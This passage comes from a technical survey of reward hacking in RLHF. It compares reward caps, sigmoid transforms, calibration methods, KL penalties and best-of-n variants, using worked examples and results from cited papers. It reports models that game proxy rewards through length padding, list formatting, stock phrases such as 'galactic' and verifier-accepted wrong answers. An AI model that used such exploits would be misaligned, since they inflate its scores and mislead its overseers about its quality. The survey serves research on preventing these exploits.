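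At every KL divergence, the log-sigmoid gave a higher win rate than the raw reward, whether the judge was a larger reward model or a prompted PaLM 2 model. At roughly equal divergence, models trained with the log-sigmoid gave fewer answers with very low scores and fewer with very high ones. They also relied less on formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional, two shortcuts that the raw reward encouraged. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the proxy, so the two may share some errors, but the PaLM 2 result makes it less likely that shared errors explain the whole gain.

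These results look better than the log-sigmoid's 47.6% in the experiment by Fu and colleagues. The KL coefficients may explain much of the gap, because Fu and colleagues used 0.005, a quarter of the smallest value that Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used with the log-sigmoid.

The log-sigmoid also helps when a developer adds two rewards together. Suppose one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another beats it 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. The raw scores have the same sum, so training favours neither answer. With the log-sigmoid at β = 1, training favours the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8, because adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities of being good on each count. In the experiments, adding log-sigmoids did much better than the best weighted sum of raw scores.

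*ODIN* (2024) tested a fixed limit on the reward (none, 2 or 4) in a large sweep of PPO runs on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. The sweep also varied the learning rate, β, PPO's own clipping, and the amount of data collected between updates. The limit applied to the score before the KL penalty was subtracted, so the penalty had no cap. Since the main form of hacking was writing longer answers, the paper compared the best GPT-4 ratings achieved at each length.

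When answers were about as long as the original model's, runs with a suitable reward limit beat the best runs without one, even though the same values of β were available to both. Without a limit, a larger β kept answers short but lowered their ratings. Both findings suggest that clipping did something a larger β could not. However, the limit needed careful tuning, and with another algorithm, ReMax, a limit of 1 could prevent the model from learning effectively. *ODIN* preferred the reward model designed to ignore length. That model beat clipping in *ODIN*'s experiments but later failed in those of Fu and colleagues.

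The three-answer example shows that capping the reward can have a different effect from weakening the optimisation. Ordinary answers score 0, good ones 2 and flawed ones an undeserved 6. With the reward capped at 2 and β = 1, the best policy gives 44.9% good answers and 0.45% flawed ones. Weakening the optimisation instead, by doubling β to 2 and leaving the reward uncapped, gives fewer good answers (22.8%) and more flawed ones (1.7%).

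The capped policy still gives more good answers when both policies have drifted equally. In the comparison above, it had drifted 0.41 nats and the uncapped policy only 0.10. With a β of about 1.31, the uncapped policy also drifts 0.41 nats, but it gives only 31.5% good answers and 6.6% flawed ones. No value of β gets it above about 36% good answers. A larger β weakens the incentive to give both good and flawed answers, whereas the cap removes only the flawed answers' undeserved advantage in reward.

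The two smooth curves do nearly as well as the cap, but only up to a point. The next table uses a different β for each reward, chosen so that training raises the probability of a good answer relative to an ordinary one by a factor of 7.4. The reference answer is ordinary, with a score of 0.

| Reward | β | Good | Flawed | When flawed answers outnumber good ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncapped | 1 | 36.2% | 19.8% | β below 0.87 |
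| Capped at 2 | 1 | 44.9% | 0.45% | Never |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.28 | 44.8% | 0.70% | β below 0.027 |
| Sigmoid | 0.19 | 44.7% | 0.83% | β below 0.025 |

With the cap, a stronger reward is safe. At β = 0.5, the best policy gives 85% good answers and 0.85% flawed ones, while the uncapped policy gives 96% flawed ones. Under the smooth curves, a flawed answer still scores slightly higher than a good one, so the best policy gives mostly flawed answers when β is small enough.

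Fu and colleagues used a β of 0.005, which is below both thresholds. At that value, the best policy under the sigmoid would give almost only flawed answers. The earlier bound on drift is too loose to rule this out, because it is 200 nats here, more than twice the drift of the runs that produced summaries without spaces. The sigmoid probably worked in these experiments because training ended well before the model reached that policy, which would also explain why the sigmoid delays hacking.

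Weaker optimisation has drawbacks, so a bound that avoids some of them is useful. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a setting in which training was already making hacks rarer among accepted answers. Raising β to 0.3 pulled the model back towards its starting mixture, which removed this benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

### When the top scores are deserved

A cap lowers every score above it, even when the score is correct. Suppose the rare answers that score 6 in the example are excellent and deserve that score. At β = 1, the best policy then has an average true quality of 1.91 without a cap and 0.93 with the cap at 2, because an excellent answer now earns no more reward than a good one. At β = 0.5, the averages are 5.84 and 1.75.

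The same tilt can therefore make the cap very helpful or very harmful, depending on whether the rare answers are actually good, which can't be determined from their scores. In related work on steering a model during decoding, Wang, Lin and colleagues found that a plain cap erased distinctions between the best answers and sometimes gave worse results than an unshaped reward. The unshaped reward's slight lead on Qwen3-4B with GRPO could be a mild case of the same problem, though the difference is small enough to be chance.

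The height of the cap also matters. Lowering the cap in the original example from 2 to 1 reduces good answers to 23.2%, hardly better than raising β to 2. Raising the cap to 4 increases flawed answers from 0.45% to 3.2%. Both caps still produce fewer flawed answers than the uncapped reward at β = 1, so the cap need not be exact, but a developer needs some idea of what a good answer scores to choose it well.

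Even a correctly placed reward ceiling can end learning early. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports that in its experiments, rewards based only on the final outcome reached their maximum within a few steps, leaving the model almost nothing to learn from. A reward that levels off smoothly keeps learning from stopping completely, but it leaves some incentive to exploit high scores.

### When the error lies below the cap

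A cap has no effect on an undeserved score that doesn't exceed it. If good answers scored 1 and flawed ones scored 2, a cap at 2 would change nothing, and flawed answers would outnumber good ones once β fell below about 0.22. Lowering the cap to 1 would remove the flawed answers' advantage in this example. But real reward models give good answers a wide range of scores, and a cap low enough to catch every undeserved score would also hide most differences in quality.

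The clearest case is a program that checks answers and gives a reward of 0 or 1, because these rewards are already bounded. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study checkers that accept every correct answer but also some wrong ones. Correct answers and accepted wrong answers both earn 1, so any formula applied to the reward gives them the same value. In their experiment with a language model, the share of answers accepted rose while the share that were correct fell.

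They also prove that which accepted answers are wrong can't be determined from a complete record of training, including every answer and reward. So no correction based only on this record can guarantee fewer wrong answers without also risking the correct ones. This limit also applies to a KL penalty. Auditing did help. In an audit, someone determines whether a sample of accepted answers is correct, and training uses those labels to discourage the errors.

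*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes training Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy instructions that a program can check. The model's instruction-following score rose from 22.2 to 41.4, but a separate score for the quality of its answers fell from 3.98 to 2.16, and the answers shrank to less than a third of their original length. No ceiling on the reward could have prevented this, because each satisfied instruction earned the intended reward.

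Learned reward models can have the same problem when a hack earns only a small bonus. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a much larger model than those above, on unbounded Bradley–Terry scores. In one experiment, the model learned to reply as a counsellor and came to begin about 60% of its replies with "Okay". In another, it learned to write short stories, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Its benchmark scores on both tasks rose at first and then fell, while the reward kept rising.

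The remedy penalises particular habits instead of high scores in general. Every five training steps, another language model reads a sample of answers, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to reward, and adds a description of any new one to a list. A judge then checks every answer for the listed habits, and the answer loses half a point for each one found.

| | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint | Late reward-model score |
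|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

The penalties improved the best checkpoint as well as the final one, which the sigmoid mostly did not do in Fu and colleagues' experiments. Baldo and colleagues did not test a bounded reward, but the counselling scores suggest that one would have worked poorly. The hacked model and the better one ended only 0.08 points apart on average, so it would be hard to find a cap that stopped the hacking without affecting the better answers.

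## Does a better calibrated reward model reduce hacking?

Better calibration of a reward model reduces hacking most clearly when it changes which answers score highest. Only rescaling the scores usually has the same effect as changing β. Methods that change the ranking, for example by removing a preference for long answers, have produced better models in several experiments, but those experiments mostly measured win rates and accuracy, not how closely the reward model's implied probabilities match people's choices.

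### How reward models become overconfident

For each pair of answers in its training data, a Bradley–Terry reward model minimises

−log σ(Δ)

where Δ is the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's. The loss is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.13 at 2 and 0.02 at 4, and it never quite reaches zero. Once the model ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores always lowers the loss further. No finite scale is then the best one, so the scale depends on how long training runs and on any regularisation, meaning an extra term that holds the scores or weights down.

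Disagreement between people would limit the reward gap between two responses if the data recorded it. If three out of four people prefer A to B, the loss on that pair is lowest at a gap of 1.1, which implies a 75% probability that a person prefers A. But many datasets contain only one judgement per pair, and a large network can fit every judgement, including the mistaken ones, with an ever larger gap.

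In the simplest case, where plain gradient descent adjusts a single gap, the gap grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so training for ten times as many steps adds about 2.3 points. When β is small, even a gap of that size produces a very large difference in probability.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, studied how a reward model widens the gap between two answers' scores. Each score is the product of a weight vector and a hidden state, which is a list of numbers summarising the prompt and answer, so the model can widen the gap by increasing the length (norm) of some hidden states. They found that Bradley–Terry training spreads these lengths out too much, and that the lengths were unstable on unseen data.

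The overconfidence may also be uneven. *When Distance Distracts* shows that the size of each training update depends on both the prediction error and the distance between the two answers' hidden states. Two answers with similar hidden states therefore produce a small update even when the model ranks them wrongly. Reward gaps could end up too large between obviously different answers and too small between subtly different ones.

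### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the standard repair for an overconfident classifier. A developer divides every score by a number T, chosen to minimise the loss on pairs that the reward model did not see in training. Suppose people's choices on such pairs look like this:

| Score gap | Implied preference | Actual preference | Implied preference with T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 62% |
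| 2 | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| 4 | 98% | 88% | 88% |

Dividing the rewards by 2 fully corrects the reward model's confidence in this example, but it doesn't change how the model ranks any pair of answers, so best-of-n would choose the same ones. GRPO without a KL penalty would also train almost identically.

With an ordinary KL penalty, setting T to 2 is the same as doubling β, which can raise or lower true quality depending on how strong the reward already was. A calibrated scale helps because β then means the same thing for different reward models, so a developer can reuse a value that worked before.

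Temperature scaling has more effect when the reward is a nonlinear function of the score. Under the sigmoid reward from the previous section, dividing the scores by 2 triples the slope at a centred reward of 4. The curve then levels off at a higher score, so the policy has more incentive to pursue very high scores. Better calibration could therefore make a bounded reward less effective at preventing reward hacking.

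A single factor can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose that at a gap of 2, the higher-scoring answer wins 86% of the time when it is shorter, but only 60% when it is longer. If the two cases are equally common, the average is 73%, which T = 2 predicts correctly. A policy that learns to write long answers will exploit the error in the second case.

Fixing both cases requires subtracting about 1.27 points from the longer answer's score and then setting T to 1.8. After the subtraction, a longer answer that led by one point trails by 0.27, so the correction changes the ranking as well as the confidence.

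Label smoothing limits a reward model's confidence during training by treating each judgement as, say, only 90% certain. The loss is then lowest when the rewards of the two responses differ by 2.2. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) included label smoothing as a baseline in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*. They used two small Gemma models, each trained once on 40,000 comparisons and once on 400,000. Smoothing changed accuracy on held-out pairs by at most 0.6 points in each of the four cases. It improved RewardBench results in three cases and worsened them in one. These results suggest that discouraging extreme confidence does little by itself to improve the ranking.

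### Penalising large scores

Hong and colleagues add a penalty called batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation to the reward model's loss. The formula they print penalises the average score in a batch. This alone would not prevent large gaps between scores, because +10 and −10 average zero. However, the gradient they give corresponds to a penalty on the size of every score, which would prevent such gaps.

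They trained 8-billion-parameter reward models with different penalty weights and tested them on RM-Bench. In its hard pairs the worse answer is longer and better formatted, while in its easy pairs the better answer is.

| Penalty weight | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
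| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed. The penalty seems to have made the reward model rely less on style, which improves accuracy when style is misleading and lowers it when style points to the right answer. This is probably a good tradeoff for preventing hacking, because a policy can add length and formatting to any answer.

The policy training results are consistent with that. With a smaller pair of reward models, the gold score stalled in the second half of training under the ordinary reward model but kept rising under the penalised one. With the 8-billion-parameter models, the penalised version cut the average answer from 2,180 characters to 1,337. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 9.0%, compared with 8.4% for the ordinary reward model, but the difference may well be noise. Hong and colleagues do not report calibration error among their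 main results, so these gains could come from better calibration or just from the reward model putting less weight on style.

However, a penalty on large scores does not reliably prevent hacking, and it failed to do so in the Gemma2-2B experiment from the previous section. Hong and colleagues also found that removing the lengths of the hidden states altogether made the reward model worse in all four of their tests, so the lengths must carry some useful information.

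*reWordBench* (2025) penalises differences in score between an answer and its paraphrase, instead of large scores in general. This roughly halved the drop in accuracy caused by rewording on RewardBench's difficult chat questions. Policies aligned with the more consistent reward model won up to 59% of comparisons against those aligned with an ordinary one. A global temperature could not have improved accuracy, because dividing both scores by T doesn't change which answer ranks higher.

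### Subtracting a known bias

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct a trained reward model's preference for longer answers. They treat each score as the sum of the answer's true quality and a bonus that depends only on length. They estimate the bonus by fitting a smooth curve to the scores of many answers of different lengths, then subtract the curve's value at each answer's length from its score. Correcting the scores of 300,000 answers takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

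Across 33 reward models, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. A fixed deduction per character lowered it only to 0.21, partly because reward models have different scales, so a deduction that is large for one can be negligible for another. The best version of the method, which combined the curve with a fixed deduction, raised average RewardBench scores by 3.11 points.

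They also used the corrected scores to choose training pairs for DPO, taking the highest- and lowest-scoring of five answers to each prompt. This raised the length-controlled win rate by about 9.5 points for Llama-3-8B and 7 points for Gemma-2-9B, compared with using the original scores. Only the order of the answers mattered, so dividing the scores by any T would have produced the same pairs. The experiment is therefore clear evidence that correcting the ranking can help even when the scale is irrelevant.

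The word "calibration" in the title means removing bias, and the evaluations do not test whether the implied probabilities are accurate. The method assumes that length is unrelated to true quality on average. If people prefer detailed answers to some questions, the correction removes some of the reward those answers deserve. The length-controlled win rate makes a similar adjustment, so it may not reveal this problem.

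### Bayesian reward models

A Bayesian reward model estimates both a score and the uncertainty in that score. Suppose the estimated gap between two answers is 3, which implies a 95% probability that the higher-scoring answer is preferred. If the uncertainty in that gap has a standard deviation of 3, averaging the sigmoid over the possible gaps lowers the probability to about 80%. Uncertainty therefore acts like a separate temperature for each pair, lowering confidence most where the estimate is least certain.

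Duan and colleagues combine this idea with a particular structure for the reward:

r = Σ θ_k · Φ_k

Here θ_k measures how strongly an answer shows feature k, and Φ_k is that feature's weight across all answers. None of these numbers can be negative, and the model's prior puts most of them close to zero, to keep only features that the preference data clearly support.

On RM-Bench's hard pairs, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.488 with an ordinary reward model to 0.123. Duan and colleagues then used best-of-n with up to 405 answers per prompt. Of the three reward models compared on Gemma-2-2B, the ordinary one gave its chosen answers the highest proxy scores, but a separate gold model scored those answers lowest. The gold model scored the Bayesian model's chosen answers highest.

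They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with PPO. GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers 50% of the time and the untrained model's 22% of the time, with the rest tied. Two human experts preferred the trained model in 51% of comparisons and the untrained one in 31%. Because both evaluations compared the trained model only with the untrained one, they show that training helped, but not that the Bayesian reward prevented hacking that an ordinary reward would have caused.

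Some of the learned features look exploitable. One of the 20 most heavily weighted features activated strongly on a refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon. Since no weight can be negative, this feature raises the refusal's score. Duan and colleagues write that their approach "naturally calibrates uncertainty", but they report no measure of calibration.

### Information-bottleneck reward models

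Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model called InfoRM that compresses each answer before scoring it. InfoRM learns a short internal description that predicts people's preferences while retaining as little other information about the answer as possible. Ideally, the compression removes irrelevant features such as padding.

Policies trained with InfoRM clearly beat those trained with an ordinary reward model and no KL penalty. The results were more mixed when the ordinary reward model had a KL penalty. This table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each side, leaving out ties:

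| Model | Helpfulness: InfoRM | Helpfulness: ordinary with KL | Harmlessness: InfoRM | Harmlessness: ordinary with KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.4% | 9.9% | 34.9% | 28.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.5% | 9.1% | 37.6% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1% | 14.7% | 29.7% | 37.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 63.1% | 12.1% | 25.1% | 27.3% |

On harmlessness, then, a KL penalty did about as well as redesigning the reward model. On helpfulness it did far worse.

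Miao and colleagues also found that answers GPT-4 identified as hacked had unusual internal representations in the reward model. They therefore penalise answers more the further their representations are from those of the starting model's answers. With this penalty, the Qwen result on harmlessness became a lead of 33.9% to 27.1%. The penalty only requires the reward model to represent unfamiliar answers differently from familiar ones, so it doesn't need accurate preference probabilities. As with the Bayesian model, the evidence is for better policies, and the main comparisons do not measure calibration.

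### Why good calibration may not last

A reward model can be almost perfectly calibrated on ordinary answers but badly calibrated on the answers the policy learns to produce. In the three-answer example, only the flawed answers have the wrong score. If people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula applied to true quality, the preferences implied by the reward model differ from the actual ones by an average of 0.1 percentage points on random pairs from the reference policy, because flawed answers are rare there. On pairs from the best policy at β = 1, the average difference is 21 points.

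Neither the reward model nor its scale changed between those two measurements. Temperature scaling on the first set of pairs would leave T at almost exactly 1, so the developer would have no warning of the second result. Fu and colleagues found that the gap between implied preferences and win rates widens at high scores, which may be a milder case of this.

Reward models can rank even ordinary answers less accurately when they come from an unfamiliar language model. Hong and colleagues measured how well reward models ranked answers to new prompts, using a scale on which 1 means perfect agreement with a gold model. An ordinary reward model's score fell from 0.705 to 0.587 when the answers came from language models that had not supplied its training data. As a policy is trained, its answers also gradually become less like those in the reward model's training data.

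The direction of the error also matters, but average calibration error doesn't measure it. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) argues that in long training runs, scoring answers too low is safer than scoring them too high. In the three-answer example, scoring the good answers 0 instead of 2 and the flawed ones correctly would leave true quality at its starting value of 0.20, while overrating the flawed answers can reduce it to almost 0. Lowering scores that are uncertain may therefore reduce hacking, even if it makes the average probability less accurate.

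### Accuracy on the policy's own answers

A cautious reward model slows training because it gives similar scores to most answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3. Dividing all scores by 2 cuts the variance to a quarter and raises this lower bound by about 60% under plain gradient ascent. The Adam optimiser would cancel much of that effect, but it could not add distinctions that are missing from the scores.

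The accompanying experiments put all rewards on a common scale, so variance there measures how well a reward model separates a policy's typical answers. The researchers used one strong reward model as the ground truth and trained others on its judgements. Some of the training pairs came from the policy itself, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, and the rest from other models. They also compressed the ground truth's scores without changing their order. The table shows five of the seven rewards tested:

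| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mix | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward ranked every pair correctly, yet it improved the policy more slowly than the less accurate rewards did, because higher reward variance speeds up learning whether or not the reward is accurate. For the first couple of epochs, a learned reward worked better than the ground truth. But with longer training, true quality levelled off sooner under the learned rewards and sometimes fell.

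Training worked poorly and tended to cause hacking when the reward model was accurate on other models' answers but not on the policy's own. A standard benchmark would have ranked the table's third reward model higher than its first, although the third was less accurate on the answers used in training. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also usually reached a given true quality with less drift.

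This evidence suggests that keeping the reward model's ranking accurate on the policy's current answers matters more than matching probabilities on a fixed set of old ones. This requires collecting new judgements during training, especially of answers whose scores have risen sharply, and using them to correct the reward model where it scores answers too highly. Temperature scaling is still an easy way to set the reward scale before choosing β. Fitting T on the policy's latest answers could also show that the reward model has become overconfident, but fixing the ranking would then require retraining or a targeted correction.

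## How does the number of samples act as a temperature in best-of-n?

In best-of-n, the number of samples acts as a temperature on the ranking of the answers. A larger n concentrates the output on the highest-ranked answers, much as a lower β does in training. The scale of the rewards makes no difference, so if a developer doubles every score, best-of-n still picks the same answers, including the flawed ones.

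### The temperature hidden in n

Rank every answer the reference policy could give to a prompt by its proxy reward, and let u be the share of answers that score below answer y. If y is one of the n candidates, it wins only if the other n − 1 all score lower, which has probability u^(n−1). Any of the n candidates could be y, so if ties never happen,

π_n(y) = π_ref(y) · n · u^(n−1) = π_ref(y) · n · exp((n − 1) · log u)

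This has the same form as the best policy π*, with log u as the reward and 1/(n − 1) as β. Best-of-2 corresponds to a β of 1, best-of-16 to 0.067 and best-of-1,000 to 0.001.

The reward log u is the log probability that an answer outscores a random answer from the reference policy. It therefore resembles the log-sigmoid reward from the section on bounded rewards, and neither reward can exceed zero. Because of this limit, best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was under the reference policy.

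The drift follows from the same formula. The average of log u over the answers best-of-n returns is −1/n, so

KL(π_n‖π_ref) = log n − (n − 1)/n

This KL divergence is 1.84 nats at n = 16 and 5.91 at n = 1,000. Even at n = 60,000, which Gao and colleagues reached, it is only 10 nats, far less than the 50 and 85 nats of the PPO runs that produced summaries without spaces.

Each n can be matched to the β that would produce the same drift in training. If the reference policy's rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the drift in training is s²/(2β²). Best-of-16 therefore drifts as far as training with β = 0.52s, and best-of-1,000 as far as training with β = 0.29s. Matching half the first β, 0.26s, would take about 4,200 samples. Because the matching β is proportional to s, best-of-n in effect normalises the reward separately for each prompt, as GRPO does.

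Many earlier papers treated the drift formula as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same bound. The actual drift is smaller when samples can tie, which includes the model writing the same answer twice. If a model gives two answers equally often and one scores higher, the drift never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n is. The first paper also shows that the formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely answer is well below 1. This is often true of long free-form answers, but not of answers to yes-or-no questions.

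### Which changes to the reward matter?

Multiplying the reward by a positive constant leaves best-of-n unchanged, as Sriraman and Block (2026) point out in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. So does applying any strictly increasing function, because it preserves the ranking. Temperature scaling, min–max scaling, the sigmoid and the log-sigmoid therefore have no effect, although several of them greatly changed the results of PPO. Subtracting a reference answer's score also has no effect, since every candidate for the prompt loses the same amount.

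Transforming two rewards before adding them can change how answers rank by total reward. Hard clipping can change the ranking even with one reward, because it gives every answer above the limit the same score. Rounding can create such ties by accident. In bfloat16, a low-precision number format common in language models, the sigmoid of any score above about 6.2 rounds to exactly 1.

The three-answer example, with its scores of 0, 2 and an undeserved 6, shows how much a tie can change. Without a cap, a flawed answer wins whenever at least one appears among the candidates, so its share is 1 − 0.999^n:

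| n | Ordinary | Good | Flawed | Average proxy reward | Average true quality | Drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 16 | 18.2% | 80.2% | 1.6% | 1.70 | 1.60 | 1.42 |
| 44 | 0.9% | 94.8% | 4.3% | 2.15 | 1.90 | 2.25 |
| 256 | 0.0% | 77.4% | 22.6% | 2.90 | 1.55 | 2.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.0% | 36.8% | 63.2% | 4.53 | 0.74 | 4.56 |

True quality peaks at n = 44 and then falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that whether best-of-n finds a rare exploit depends on how often the original model produces it and how many answers the developer draws. Here, the exploit usually doesn't appear in 16 samples but usually does in 1,000.

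With rewards capped at 2, good and flawed answers tie. If the code breaks ties at random, it picks a flawed answer about 1% of the time, which is how often flawed answers appear, however large n gets. As in training, the cap would do harm if the rare answers really were good enough to score 6.

Best-of-n does much better in this example than training with a KL penalty. At β = 1 the trained policy drifts 1.20 nats and gives 36.2% good answers and 19.8% flawed ones, while best-of-16 drifts slightly further and gives 80.2% and 1.6%. The difference arises because best-of-n depends only on how the answers rank, so it would choose the flawed answer just as often with a score of 2.01 as with a score of 6. The disadvantage is that an excellent answer also gets no extra weight for the size of its lead, so best-of-n earns less proxy reward than the trained policy (1.70 against 1.91) despite drifting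 further. This loss seems small with real reward models, since Monteiro Paes and colleagues found best-of-n close to the theoretical limit on both of their tasks.

A large n can also reduce variety. If one answer outscores 99% of the others and another outscores 98%, best-of-16 multiplies the first answer's probability relative to the second's by only 1.2. Best-of-1,000 multiplies it by about 25,000, even if no reader could tell which answer is better.

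### Soft best-of-n brings the scale back

Soft best-of-n draws n candidates as before but picks one at random instead of always taking the top one. Candidate i has probability

exp(r_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(r_j/τ)

In soft best-of-n, a temperature τ near zero gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very high τ gives the reference policy. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), which introduced the method, proves that as n grows, the output approaches the optimal policy π* for training with β = τ. For rewards between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the two is at most sinh²(1/(2τ))/n. By this bound, guaranteeing a divergence below 0.01 nats takes about 140 samples at τ = 0.5 and about 550,000 at τ = 0.1.

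Soft best-of-n divides each reward r by τ, so the scale of the rewards matters again. In the three-answer example with n = 1,000 and τ = 1, it returns a flawed answer about 17% of the time. Doubling every score raises that to about 61%, nearly as high as for ordinary best-of-n.

Reducing n is sometimes a better way to weaken the selection than softening it. At τ = 1 and n = 1,000, average true quality is 0.75, barely above the 0.74 of standard best-of-1,000, because soft selection returns many more ordinary answers. Reducing n to 44 would raise true quality to 1.90 and require far less computation.

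Soft selection removes one danger of a very large n. With ordinary best-of-n, the average error in the chosen answer's reward keeps growing as n increases. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026), which uses soft selection to protect private data, proves that the error then approaches a fixed limit.

An experiment on robots found a modest benefit. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, had a model propose 75 short sequences of arm movements at a time, and a simulator scored each for safety and progress. They added three kinds of error to the simulator and measured how often the robot completed its task without breaking a safety rule. Soft selection used one of four temperatures, and the table shows the most successful one for each error, relative to the typical spread of the scores:

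| Error in the simulator | No selection | Best-of-75 | Soft best-of-75 | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 43.8% | 48.7% | 53.0% | 1/16 |
| Arm responds too strongly | 43.8% | 47.8% | 52.2% | 1/8 |
| Noise in object positions | 43.8% | 44.5% | 45.8% | 1/2 |

The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the same episodes were used to choose the best temperature and to measure the gains. Surprisingly, soft selection with either kind of faulty arm did better than the 49.8% that ordinary best-of-75 achieved with an error-free simulator. The score covers only the next five control steps, so softening may also have compensated for flaws in the score itself.

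Khattar and colleagues also tried a safety filter, which allowed only actions that the simulator, with noise in the object positions, predicted to be safe. The number of unsafe choices still rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75, because the larger search found more unsafe actions that passed the filter.

### Best-of-Poisson

Ordinary best-of-n can't be adjusted very finely, because n must be a whole number. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) proposes Best-of-Poisson, which chooses n at random for each prompt. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with average μ, adds one, generates that many answers and keeps the best. The developer can set μ to any positive value.

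The Poisson distribution turns the powers of u in ordinary best-of-n into an exponential. An answer's probability is multiplied by

(μu + 1) · exp(μ(u − 1))

This is close to the exponential tilt of π*. At the same average reward, the drift of Best-of-Poisson is at most 0.007 nats above the theoretical minimum. That result assumes the rewards are percentile ranks, spread evenly from 0 to 1. Khalaf and colleagues describe the method as an approximation to RLHF, but this applies to RLHF trained on percentile ranks, which can differ a lot from RLHF trained on raw scores. Like ordinary best-of-n, Best-of-Poisson is unaffected by the reward scale.

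### When does a larger n make answers worse?

Let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at percentile u of the proxy reward. The average quality of best-of-n is then

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du

with u running from 0 to 1. As n grows, the weight n · u^(n−1) moves towards the top of the ranking. At n = 64, nearly half of it is above the 99th percentile. A reward model can therefore rank answers well on average and still ruin best-of-n because of errors in the top 1%.

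Khalaf and colleagues use the slope of Q at each end to predict one of four outcomes. If Q rises at both ends, a larger n keeps helping. If it rises at the bottom and falls at the top, quality improves and then declines, which is the usual pattern of reward hacking. If it falls at the bottom and rises at the top, quality declines and then improves. If it falls at both ends, any selection does harm. They call the decline inevitable because they prove that V(n) can change direction at most once.

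The theorem is too strong as stated. If we add a fourth kind of answer to the three-answer example, with a frequency of one in a million, a score of 8 and a true quality of 2, true quality peaks near n = 44, falls almost to zero at n = 10,000 and is back near 2 by n = 5 million, so it turns twice. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a weaker rule that allows for this, which is that V(n) can't turn more often than Q does. The four outcomes therefore hold when Q turns at most once. V(n) still inevitably declines at large enough n whenever Q falls at the highest scores.

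Gui and colleagues also ask what kind of error makes Q fall. They assume that true quality is bounded and that the reward model's error is independent of it. There are then three regimes:

| Distribution of errors | True quality as n grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Slowly approaches the best possible |
| Laplace (tails shrink exponentially) | Levels off below the best possible |
| Heavy-tailed | Returns to the quality of a random answer |

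A very high score can come from a good answer with a large error, or from a bad answer with a slightly larger one. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, an error of 4 is 90 times as likely as an error of 5, so the good answer is a much better explanation. With a heavy tail whose density falls as 1/x⁴, an error of 99 is only 4% more likely than an error of 100, so the score is almost no evidence of quality.

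With heavy-tailed errors, the decline can start at a small n. When half of all answers are right and the errors follow a common heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), the best n is only 11, even if the errors are tripled in size. With lighter but still heavy tails, the decline can start beyond any n the developer has tried. In the simulations, errors with 30 degrees of freedom had caused no decline by n = 512, although in theory they eventually must.

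The three regimes no longer hold when the reward model's errors depend on answer quality. If the errors are largest on the worst answers, best-of-n can do worse than choosing at random, even when the errors are normally distributed. In one simulation where best-of-n got worse, the reward model still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

### Choosing n from labelled answers

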